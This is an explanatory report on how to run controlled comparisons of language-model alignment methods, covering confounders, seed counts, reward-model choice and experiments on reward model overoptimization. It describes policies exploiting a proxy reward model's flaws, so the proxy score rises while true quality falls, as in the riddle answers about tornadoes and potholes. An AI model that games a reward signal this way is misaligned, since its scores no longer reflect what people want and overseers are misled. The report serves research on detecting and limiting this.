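# Designing Controlled Comparisons of Alignment Methods: Choosing Datasets, Tasks, Models and Reward Models

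## What a controlled comparison fixes and what it varies

A controlled comparison of alignment methods is an experiment in which researchers train the same language model in two or more ways, keep everything else equal, and measure which way produced the better model. An alignment method is a training procedure that brings a model's answers closer to what people want, such as helpfulness, honesty or correct arithmetic. Researchers have published dozens of these methods. To compare two, an experimenter needs a dataset, a task, a model to train and a way to score the result, and changing any of these can change which method does best. The model's size and the data it originally learned from matter most for how widely a result applies.

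Most new methods are introduced in papers that compare them with a few older ones, using a setup their inventors chose. Scores from different papers therefore can't be compared directly, a complaint that Li (2026) makes about the whole literature in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*. Three papers from 2026 illustrate how setups differ. *SLIME* (2026) tested its method on Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, which have three or four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). One of its tests was Arena-Hard, in which a judge model compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model. The usual reference was too strong for models this small, so the experimenters used answers from Gemma3-4B instead, and their scores can't be compared with those from the standard version. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) used Llama-3-8B-Instruct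 and Mistral-7B-Instruct. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026), which proposes a way to filter training data, worked mainly with an Instruct version of Mistral 7B, on 10,000 examples from a public collection called UltraFeedback, with GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges.

All three papers include the same older method, SimPO, among their baselines, but this is of limited help in comparing their results. A two-point lead over SimPO on a 3B model is not equivalent to a two-point lead on an 8B model scored by a different judge.

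### From base model to score

Alignment training starts from a base model, a network trained to predict the next word in a huge body of text. A base model continues the text it is given and doesn't reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base completing a sentence about the American president in 2006. The model gives the right name, then continues with unrelated text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

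*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the classic recipe for turning a base model into an assistant, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Hired labelers first wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained the base model to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Next, the labelers ranked four to nine model-written answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Such rankings can be split into preference data, in which each example consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label for the better one. OpenAI used this data to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Finally, the SFT model wrote answers to 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the SFT model to make high-scoring answers more likely.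 In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy.

The main evaluation of InstructGPT measured human labelers' preferences on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. Today, another language model often judges the outputs instead. When a task has a right answer, a program can check the output against a known solution or run the code through a test suite. The same check can replace the reward model during training. Lambert counts this practice, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as the newest of three kinds of post-training, alongside SFT and preference training.

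### The three formulas

A reward model has to produce numbers, while preference data record only choices. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects the two. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of a person preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ (winner and loser) for a prompt $x$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

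Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A gap of zero means a 50% chance, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The reward model learns its scores by minimizing the loss

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all pairs in the data. The penalty for each pair grows as the reward model assigns a lower probability to the choice people made. The penalty is 0.13 for a pair in the right order with a gap of 2, 0.69 for a tie, and 2.13 for a pair in the wrong order with the same gap of 2. Since only gaps enter the formula, adding a constant to every score does not change the penalty. A score of 3 from one reward model is therefore not comparable to a score of 3 from another, and an experimenter who trains two policies on two reward models cannot compare the policies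 by the rewards they earned.

Policy training then aims at high reward, with a brake:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model it started from, usually the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the frozen copy's. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. A method with a small $\beta$ can therefore look better than a rival merely because its policy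 was allowed to move further from the reference or, worse, because it moved toward answers that the reward model overrates.

The DPO loss comes out of this same objective by a few lines of algebra. For any reward, the policy that maximizes the objective has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

That is, take the reference model's probability for each answer, scale it up where the reward is high and down where it is low, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that the total comes to one. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But one can turn the equation round and express the reward through the policy:

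$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two answers to one prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels, and the reward-model loss becomes a loss for the policy itself. Let $h(y)$ be the logarithm of the ratio $\pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which is positive when the policy gives answer $y$ a higher probability than the frozen copy does. The loss is then

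$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

At the start, the policy and the reference are identical, so $h$ is zero for every answer and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other, with most weight on the pairs that the policy still has in the wrong order. Training requires neither a separate reward model nor sampling answers from the policy. SimPO and many other methods keep this outline but change the loss. This family of methods is called direct alignment algorithms.

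Three more procedures recur in this report. PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), trains the policy on its own scored answers and clips the objective to remove the incentive to change an answer's probability too much in a single update. GRPO, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes it, is a similar algorithm that drops PPO's critic, an extra network that estimates expected reward, and instead compares each answer with a group of other answers to the same prompt. In best-of-n sampling, which involves no training, the model writes n answers and the user keeps the one with the highest reward.

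### How a choice becomes a confounder

The runs that use one method form one arm of a comparison. A confounder is anything besides the method that differs between the arms and could explain the result. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024) separated four ingredients that papers tend to change together: the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model, and the prompts used to train the policy. It changed them one at a time and got the largest improvements from better preference data. So if a new method comes with a new dataset, the dataset is the first confounder to check.

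It is hard to hold the data equal when comparing DPO with PPO, because they learn from different text even when given the same preference pairs. DPO learns from the fixed answers in those pairs, while PPO uses the pairs to train a reward model and then learns from new answers it generates itself. PPO also requires a choice of reward model size, which DPO does not. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for all its policies, including the 175-billion-parameter one, partly because training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable. If the reward model is much larger than the policy, PPO gets help from a larger model that DPO doesn't have.

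The choice of policy can also confound a comparison. Two models with 7 billion parameters may differ in architecture, pretraining data and how much instruction training they have already had, so if each method is tested on a different model, the effect of the method can't be separated from the effect of the model. Starting both methods from the same weights removes this confounder, but it doesn't show how they would compare from other starting weights.

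Tuning is the confounder authors most easily overlook, since they know their own method best and have every reason to search for settings that suit it. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) gave a group of direct alignment algorithms the same SFT stage and the same search over settings, and many of the advantages reported in earlier papers disappeared. Equal tuning here means putting the same effort into each method's search, not using the same settings, because a single learning rate would favor whichever method works best at that rate.

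The choice of target task can favour some models or methods over others. OpenAI's evaluation prompts came from people who had been using earlier InstructGPT models, and the InstructGPT paper acknowledges that such prompts probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Tasks with checkable answers also favour methods that can train against the check, and better results on those tasks may not predict better results in open conversation.

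Even trained human judges are imprecise, and InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Model judges are known to favor long answers, so the AlpacaEval benchmark reports a length-controlled win rate beside the raw one. If one method makes answers longer, a judge with this bias will score it as an improvement whether or not the content got better. The reward model used to train a policy should not also judge it, because any flaw the policy has learned to exploit will count in its favor. Less obvious evaluation settings matter too. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) traced shifts in test scores to the prompt format, the sampling method, and even the hardware and software used for evaluation.

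### When the winner depends on the size

Suppose an experimenter holds all of this equal, compares methods A and B on a 1-billion-parameter model, and then repeats the experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model. The scores below are invented.

| Percent correct | Method A | Method B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B parameters | 42 | 38 | +4 |
| 7B parameters | 70 | 75 | −5 |

A wins by 4 points at the small size, and B wins by 5 at the large one. Statisticians call this an interaction, which means that the difference between two methods depends on some other choice, in this case size. The interaction here is 9 points, the total change in the gap between A and B. Averaged over both sizes, A scores 56 and B scores 56.5, so a paper that printed only averages would show almost a tie and hide the reversal. An interaction can also occur without a reversal. If A's lead had only shrunk from 4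 points to 1, that would still be an interaction, and a reason to doubt that A would keep its lead at 70B.

An interaction remains however well each experiment is controlled. Both rows of the table could come from flawless experiments, but someone who ran only the first would have a true result that would mislead anyone training a 7B model. The same can happen across datasets, model families or judges.

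The evidence a comparison needs depends on the claim an author is making. Equal conditions and enough repeated runs can establish that A beat B in one setup, with one model, one dataset and one test. The claim that A beats B in general extends to setups nobody has tried, so it needs results from many setups that differ in the ways users' setups differ. More runs of the same configuration add no support for it. The claim that A will beat B at a larger size is a forecast, which needs results at a series of sizes, a trend in the gap between the methods, and some reason to think the trend continues past the largest size tested.

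Papers move between a general claim about a method and a narrower claim about their experiments within a page or two. The abstract of the DPO paper states that DPO can align models with human preferences as well as existing methods or better. The introduction limits the claim to the experiments, stating that DPO was at least as effective as existing methods in tasks such as sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

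### How many runs

Even the modest claim about one setup can be wrong by chance. A training run involves random choices, such as the order of the data, the starting values of any added weights and the answers sampled from the policy. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so the same recipe run with a different seed gives a different model with a different score.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained models to reason in Greek and saw no gain in accuracy. They built five more training corpora to try to fix this before finding that changing the seed alone moved scores more than any effect of data or recipe they had been trying to interpret. One configuration, run with three different seeds, scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Reinforcement learning researchers had met the same problem earlier, with simulated robots. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018),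 in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared two sets of five runs of the same program, each run with a different seed, and found a statistically significant difference between the sets (p = 0.031).

The number of runs that guards against this follows from a short calculation. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the score across seeds and $d$ the true difference one hopes to detect. With $n$ runs in each arm, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. To pass the usual 5% test, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For a real difference to pass in 80% of experiments (statisticians say: with 80% power), it must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that line. Setting $d$ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives

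$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, s^2}{d^2}$$

With a standard deviation of 2 points and a difference of 2 points, $n$ is 2 × 7.84 × 4 / 4 = 15.7, which rounds up to 16 runs per arm, or 32 in all. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

| Runs per arm | d = 1 point | d = 2 points | d = 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
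| s = 2 | 63 | 16 | 4 |
| s = 4.4 | 304 | 76 | 19 |

All three rows are realistic. The Greek experiments had a standard deviation of 4.4. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents tried to improve a 4B model, most scores varied by one to three points across three seeds. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports only about 0.3 for a score averaged over 14 benchmarks. Experimenters have to measure $s$ in their own setup, and Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, warns that it must be the spread between independent runs, not the variation between checkpoints of one run or the uncertainty from a short test. Verma also points out that lowering $s$ can take less compute than adding runs. In one of his setups, a standard deviation about a third as large reduced the number of seeds required from 56 to about 7.

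The small run counts in the table are too low because the formula treats $s$ as known, but in practice it is estimated from the same few runs. The t-test accounts for this and requires 17 runs where the formula gives 16, and 6 where it gives 4. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) advises against relying on fewer than five runs per arm. A pilot study can also lead to too few runs. In an example from Colas and colleagues, five pilot runs underestimate the standard deviation by 40%, so the experimenter plans 7 runs when 17 are needed.

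Detecting an interaction takes even more runs, because an interaction is a difference between two differences and has twice the variance of a single difference. If $s$ is 2 points, detecting an interaction of 2 points takes 32 runs in each of the four cells of a two-by-two design, or 128 in total. Five runs per cell would be enough to detect an interaction as large as the invented 9 points.

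## Replacing human judges with a large reward model: the overoptimization experiments

Tracking how a model's quality changes during training takes far more judgments than one comparison at the end, and human judgments are expensive. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers $242 to judge one model's answers to 805 instructions, and the win rate still had a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. At that price, measuring eight policies at twenty points in training would cost almost $39,000.

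Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human judges by using a large reward model in their place. They treated this gold reward model's scores as the truth. They used it to label pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and scored the same answers with the gold model. Because the gold model was inexpensive to query, they could measure the true score often enough to fit curves to it.

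The curves show overoptimization, the stage at which the proxy score still rises while the true score falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

### The design

The gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, and every other network also came from the GPT-3 family. The policies had 1.2 or 6 billion parameters and had gone through SFT. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The policy generated pairs of answers, and the gold model labeled 100,000 of them, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. Gao and colleagues held out 10% of the pairs to measure how well each proxy predicted the gold model's labels.

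In the main experiment, they kept the 1.2B policy and the 90,000 training pairs fixed and varied only the size of the proxy reward model. They optimized against each proxy with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and separately with best-of-n sampling. Afterwards they shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. A positive gold score therefore means an improvement over the SFT model.

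One test question in these experiments is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 answers, a 12M proxy reward model picked the correct one, a sponge. From 100 answers, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34.

### Two laws and where they peak

Gao and colleagues measured how far optimization had gone by the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. KL behaves like a squared distance, so they worked with its square root, $d$. Averaged over many prompts, the gold score $R$ followed a different curve for each method:

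$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The logarithm is natural, and each method has its own fitted $a$ and $b$. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $b$ sets how strongly the proxy's errors lower it later.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $a - 2bd$, so the peak is at $d = a/(2b)$, with height $a^2/(4b)$. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $a - b - b\log d$, so the peak is at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, with height $be^{a/b-1}$.

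If $a$ = 1 and $b$ = 0.2 for best-of-n (invented values), the gold score peaks at 1.25, where $d$ = 2.5 and KL is 6.25. If $a$ = 0.6 and $b$ = 0.2 for reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at 1.48, where $d$ = 7.39 and KL is 54.6.

For best-of-n, a formula gives the KL from n alone. Rank all the answers the policy could give by proxy score, and let $u$ be the fraction that score lower than a given answer. For a random answer, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ answers it has the density $nu^{n-1}$, which is concentrated near 1. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the answers that best-of-n selects, and the average of $\log u$ over those answers is $-1/n$, so

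$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last column below uses the invented best-of-n coefficients.

| n | KL | d | Gold score (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The formula assumes that the policy never gives the same answer twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that it is in general only an upper limit on the true KL. If a model has two equally likely answers, the true KL can never exceed log 2, or 0.69, however large n is. The formula is accurate when repeats among the n answers are unlikely, as with long free text, but can be far off for very short answers.

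Gao and colleagues settled on their best-of-n law when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (a KL of 5.9). They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 (a KL of 10.0), and the law predicted the new scores well. A successful advance prediction is much better evidence than a close fit to existing data, because people who try several formulas on data they can see will usually find one that fits. In the invented example, the gold score rises up to n = 1,000, so the experimenters could have predicted a fall only by using the formula.

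The experimenters tested the reinforcement learning law less strictly. They fitted it to the low-KL data and checked it against the rest, but they already had the high-KL data when they chose the law's form. They also concede that the law probably fails near the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

### Larger proxies, more comparisons, larger policies

Larger proxies allowed more optimization before the gold score fell. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $a$ fitted every proxy size, while $b$ shrank as the proxies grew. Because $b$ appears in an exponent, small changes in it can move the peak a lot. In the invented example, lowering $b$ from 0.20 to 0.18 moves the peak from a KL of 55 to 106 and raises the peak score from 1.48 to 1.86. The trend holds over a thousandfold range of proxy sizes, which makes it the best supported of the paper's findings on size. Gao and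 colleagues left out two even smaller proxies, which did little better than chance and didn't fit the trend.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size learned almost nothing. Training on 2,000 comparisons brought the held-out loss to 0.686, where pure guessing gives 0.693. Going over the same 2,000 four times brought it to 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 brought it to 0.655, so the proxies needed new comparisons rather than more training steps. The researchers were surprised that larger proxies needed as many comparisons as smaller ones to start learning, since other results inside OpenAI suggested otherwise, and they warn that this may be a quirk of their setup. They found only weak evidence that a proxy's held-out loss predicts how well it withstands optimization.

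Experimenters can also collect the comparisons in rounds, training a new proxy each time on answers from the latest policy. If $a$ and $b$ stay constant and each of $k$ rounds covers a distance of $d/k$, the reinforcement learning law gives a total score of

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d) + b\,d\log k$$

The last term is the benefit of working in rounds. It grows by $0.69\,bd$ when one round becomes two, but only by $0.29\,bd$ when three become four. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports a similar pattern in practice. With most ways of running the rounds, gains tapered off after the third, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth.

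There is much less evidence on policy size, because Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes. The 6B policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2B policy and gained less from optimization. They had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy's flaws sooner, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Wolf and colleagues later cited this result as one reason to experiment on a 410M policy, which is about a third the size of Gao and colleagues' smaller policy.

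Two later experiments found that policy size does matter. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. The win rates rose and then fell as KL grew, much like Gao's gold scores. When the KL constraint was loose, most runs did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The 1B model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the 6.9B model was less prone to it.

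The two results are compatible. Gao and colleagues kept the proxy reward model fixed when they varied policy size, but DPO has no separate reward model, so a larger DPO policy also brings a larger implicit reward model. Gao and colleagues had already found that larger reward models are more robust to overoptimization. It is less clear which of the two laws describes DPO. The reinforcement learning law fit Rafailov and colleagues' results well, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well, and the best-of-n law is a quadratic in $d$.

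The other experiment kept the reward model separate from the policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained Qwen3 policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories. A 4B judge picked the better of two new answers at each step, and a 32B gold model from the same family scored the results. With a judge that reasoned before giving its verdict, the 8B policy peaked around step 130 and the 4B policy around step 320, while the two smaller ones were still near their best at the end of the roughly 460 recorded steps. With a judge that answered directly, larger policies reached higher scores. These peaks are measured in training steps, not KL, so they don't contradict Gao's measurements, but they make it unsafe to assume that a result from a small policy will hold for a large one.

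### Why KL is not a common scale

As KL increased, the gold score rose and then fell much more slowly with PPO than with best-of-n. Best-of-n picks from n answers sampled from the starting policy, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. In PPO, each update builds on the previous one, and without a KL penalty the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Much of that movement may be unrelated to quality. A policy can change its phrasing in ways that affect neither reward model's score, and every such change adds to the KL. A small, well-aimed change can also alter a policy's behavior substantially while adding very little KL. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL measures progress well within one method but should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods.

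In the invented curves, best-of-n scores 1.25 at a KL of 6.25, while reinforcement learning scores 1.04. The two are practically tied at a KL of 10, and at 54.6 reinforcement learning reaches 1.48, a score best-of-n never reaches. Someone who compared the methods at a single KL could find either one better, or a tie, depending on the KL they chose. The same problem affects comparisons of PPO-style and DPO-style training at matched KL, such as the one by Tang and colleagues in 2024.

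Plotting the gold score against the proxy score made the two methods look more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to match best-of-n, but then reached a higher peak gold score. An experimenter can avoid choosing a common scale by comparing each method at its own best point, provided they find that point with data not used for the final test.

Gao and colleagues also tried PPO with various KL penalties. At any given KL, the gold score was the same with or without a penalty, so the penalty worked like early stopping. However, they mostly used default PPO settings and warn that this finding may be especially sensitive to them.

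### Would people agree with the gold model?

When the proxy ranked 30,000 answers to the sponge question, the top answer was a pothole, described as a structural weakness that lets water in. The gold model scored this answer 0.55, above the 0.48 it had given the sponge, so the experiment counted it as an improvement, though most people would call it worse. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their setup is that it leaves out any mismatch between the gold model's labels and what people want.

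The gold model and the proxies were all GPT-3 models, which may have made this worse because they could make the same errors. If the gold model and a proxy overrate the same bad answers, both scores rise and the experiment doesn't detect the overoptimization, so the design probably understates the problem.

The gold model's labels were also unrealistically clean. They were always consistent, whereas human annotators often disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the experiment with open models to test ways of combining five proxies' scores into one. They ran it both with clean labels and with 25% of the labels flipped. With clean labels, averaging the five scores prevented overoptimization under best-of-n sampling. With flipped labels, averaging failed but taking the lowest score still worked, so testing only with clean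 labels would have made averaging look safe.

AlpacaFarm tested more directly whether simulated judges rank alignment methods as people do. Dubois and colleagues used a pool of 13 simulated annotators, built from several commercial language models with different prompts, and flipped a quarter of the training labels at random. They trained LLaMA 7B models with several methods in two pipelines, one with simulated labels and judges and the other with human labels and judges. The two pipelines' rankings of the methods had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 means the same order.

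That correlation is somewhat inflated because it includes ready-made models, such as GPT-4 and an untuned LLaMA 7B, which are easy to rank. For the six models the team trained itself, the correlation was 0.94, which corresponds to one neighboring pair swapping places. DPO tied with PPO in the simulation, but the team never trained a DPO model on human labels, so nobody checked whether the tie holds with human feedback.

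Dubois and colleagues also tried a single GPT-4 prompt as the annotator. It agreed with the majority of human annotators about as often as another person did, 65% of the time against 66%. Yet training on its labels produced no overoptimization at all and made best-of-1,024 sampling look much better than PPO, which strongly disagreed with the human results. The noisy pool reproduced the rise and fall that human labels had caused. So a judge can agree with people on individual pairs and still give the wrong verdict on methods. (Gao's clean labels did produce overoptimization, perhaps because most of the proxies were far smaller than the gold model and could not copy it well.)

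Training on the noisy pool's labels did not improve the model, though. People preferred the resulting PPO model's answers to the reference model's 43% of the time, compared with 44% for the SFT model it started from and 55% for PPO trained on human labels. A simulation can therefore be good for ranking methods even if training on its labels does not produce good models.

Adding a second judge at the end is a check that takes fewer resources. Raychev and colleagues' gold model favored the policies trained with direct-answer judges in seven of eight matched settings. They then had a different, larger Qwen3 model judge outputs from two of these settings, and it favored the same side in 42 of 80 cases, barely more than chance.

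### A 70B gold model and a law for data

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias reused Gao's design with larger and more varied models in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. The gold model was a 70-billion-parameter model built on Llama. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the answers. Because the judge and the models under test came from different developers, they are less likely to share blind spots.

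They also ran a version with noisy labels for the two smaller proxies. They drew each label at random with the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives, instead of always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. This changed 33.6% of the labels, mostly on pairs with similar scores.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues derived one from a simple model in which gold scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The gain over the starting policy, with $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, obeys

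$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Leaving out the constants, the gain grows as the square root of $\min(\log M, K)$.

The largest of $m$ draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, so they can't identify an answer better than the best of $2M$ draws. The KL budget sets a similar limit, because picking the best of $n$ answers uses a KL of about $\log n$, so a budget of $K$ allows a choice among roughly $e^K$ answers. The lower of the two limits applies. Aouad and colleagues also proved that suitable comparisons and policies can come within a constant factor of it.

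When data is plentiful, the gain grows with $\sqrt{K}$, which is $d$, matching the early, nearly straight part of Gao's best-of-n curve. When $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, further optimization brings no gain and may do harm. The new law levels off there, while Gao's curves turn down, because the law describes the best available gain rather than the score of an overoptimized policy.

The law implies sharply diminishing returns to data. If $p$ is 1, doubling the comparisons from 300,000 to 600,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by less than 3% and justifies only about 0.7 more KL.

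To test it, Aouad and colleagues trained ten proxies of each kind on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They scored best-of-n for n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded each proxy's highest gold score. For the 0.6B proxy with clean labels, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, against 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. But $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fitted the 0.6B results slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ did. The advantage of $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ was statistically significant for the two larger proxies with clean labels. The results are therefore good evidence that returns to data diminish this fast, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Gao's threshold of about 2,000 comparisons was probably specific to the earlier setup, since the line already fits at 600.

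The experiment mostly tests the $\log M$ half of the law. Aouad and colleagues reweighted the sampled answers to imitate an ideally trained policy instead of training one with reinforcement learning, and they got similar fits. They did not compare the gold model with people. Their noise is also less harmful than human noise, because random errors average out as the number of comparisons grows, whereas a bias that most annotators share, such as a preference for long answers, remains at any $M$.

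## Choosing the reward model: why the most accurate one need not train the best model

The overoptimization experiments varied the reward model on purpose. Most comparisons of alignment methods use a single reward model, trained or downloaded, for every method that needs one, and it is usually the most accurate one available. Accuracy is the share of held-out preference pairs in which the reward model gives the better answer the higher score, so random guessing gets 50%. It depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model that scores two answers 5 and 1 gets the same credit as one that scores them 5 and 4.99.

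### What the benchmarks predict

Researchers usually compare reward models on RewardBench, a public collection of such pairs from 2024. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor. Most of its prompts come with four answers, only one of them correct, so random guessing scores 25% on them. The 1,865 prompts cover factuality, precise instructions, math, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. About 70% are previously unused questions from real users, which lowers the risk of contamination (test questions appearing in training data).

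Scoring an 8B reward model on this benchmark takes about eight minutes. A single PPO run took Malik and colleagues two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours, so a benchmark that predicted the result of training would save a lot of compute.

RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models perform in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick from the same 16 answers to each question, using questions from seven other benchmarks. The average quality of a model's picks correlated with its RewardBench 2 score at 0.87. *RMB* (2024), an earlier benchmark, also used best-of-n to test how its scores relate to alignment performance.

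PPO gave a different picture. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training. (The two right-hand columns below come from different sets of tasks, so they can't be compared with each other.)

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
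| Nine built on Tulu models, familiar prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three built on Tulu, deliberately bad | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, unfamiliar prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The benchmark separates broken reward models from working ones. But among the nine in the top row, a 19-point spread in accuracy made almost no difference to the policy, and the best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. The three most accurate reward models made the best picks in best-of-16 but barely improved the policy.

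Those three descend from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. That model and the Tulu policy started from the same Meta base model and differ only in their later training, so a shared pretrained base was not enough to prevent the gap. Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained. The cause is unclear, but they found that reward models score text slightly higher when it was written by the model they were built on. This would matter in any comparison where only some policies share the reward model's ancestry. Malik and colleagues advise using a high-scoring reward model's recipe to train a new one from one's own policy, instead of downloading the finished model.

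### Nineteen points of accuracy, no gain

Ivison and colleagues had found the same problem a year earlier. They built four reward models by training the 13B and 70B versions of Tulu 2 on either UltraFeedback alone or a larger mixture of six datasets. They then used each reward model to train the same 13B policy with PPO on the same UltraFeedback prompts. Before PPO, the policy solved 46.0% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K and averaged 56.8 across all evaluations.

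| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 gain | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Overall average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
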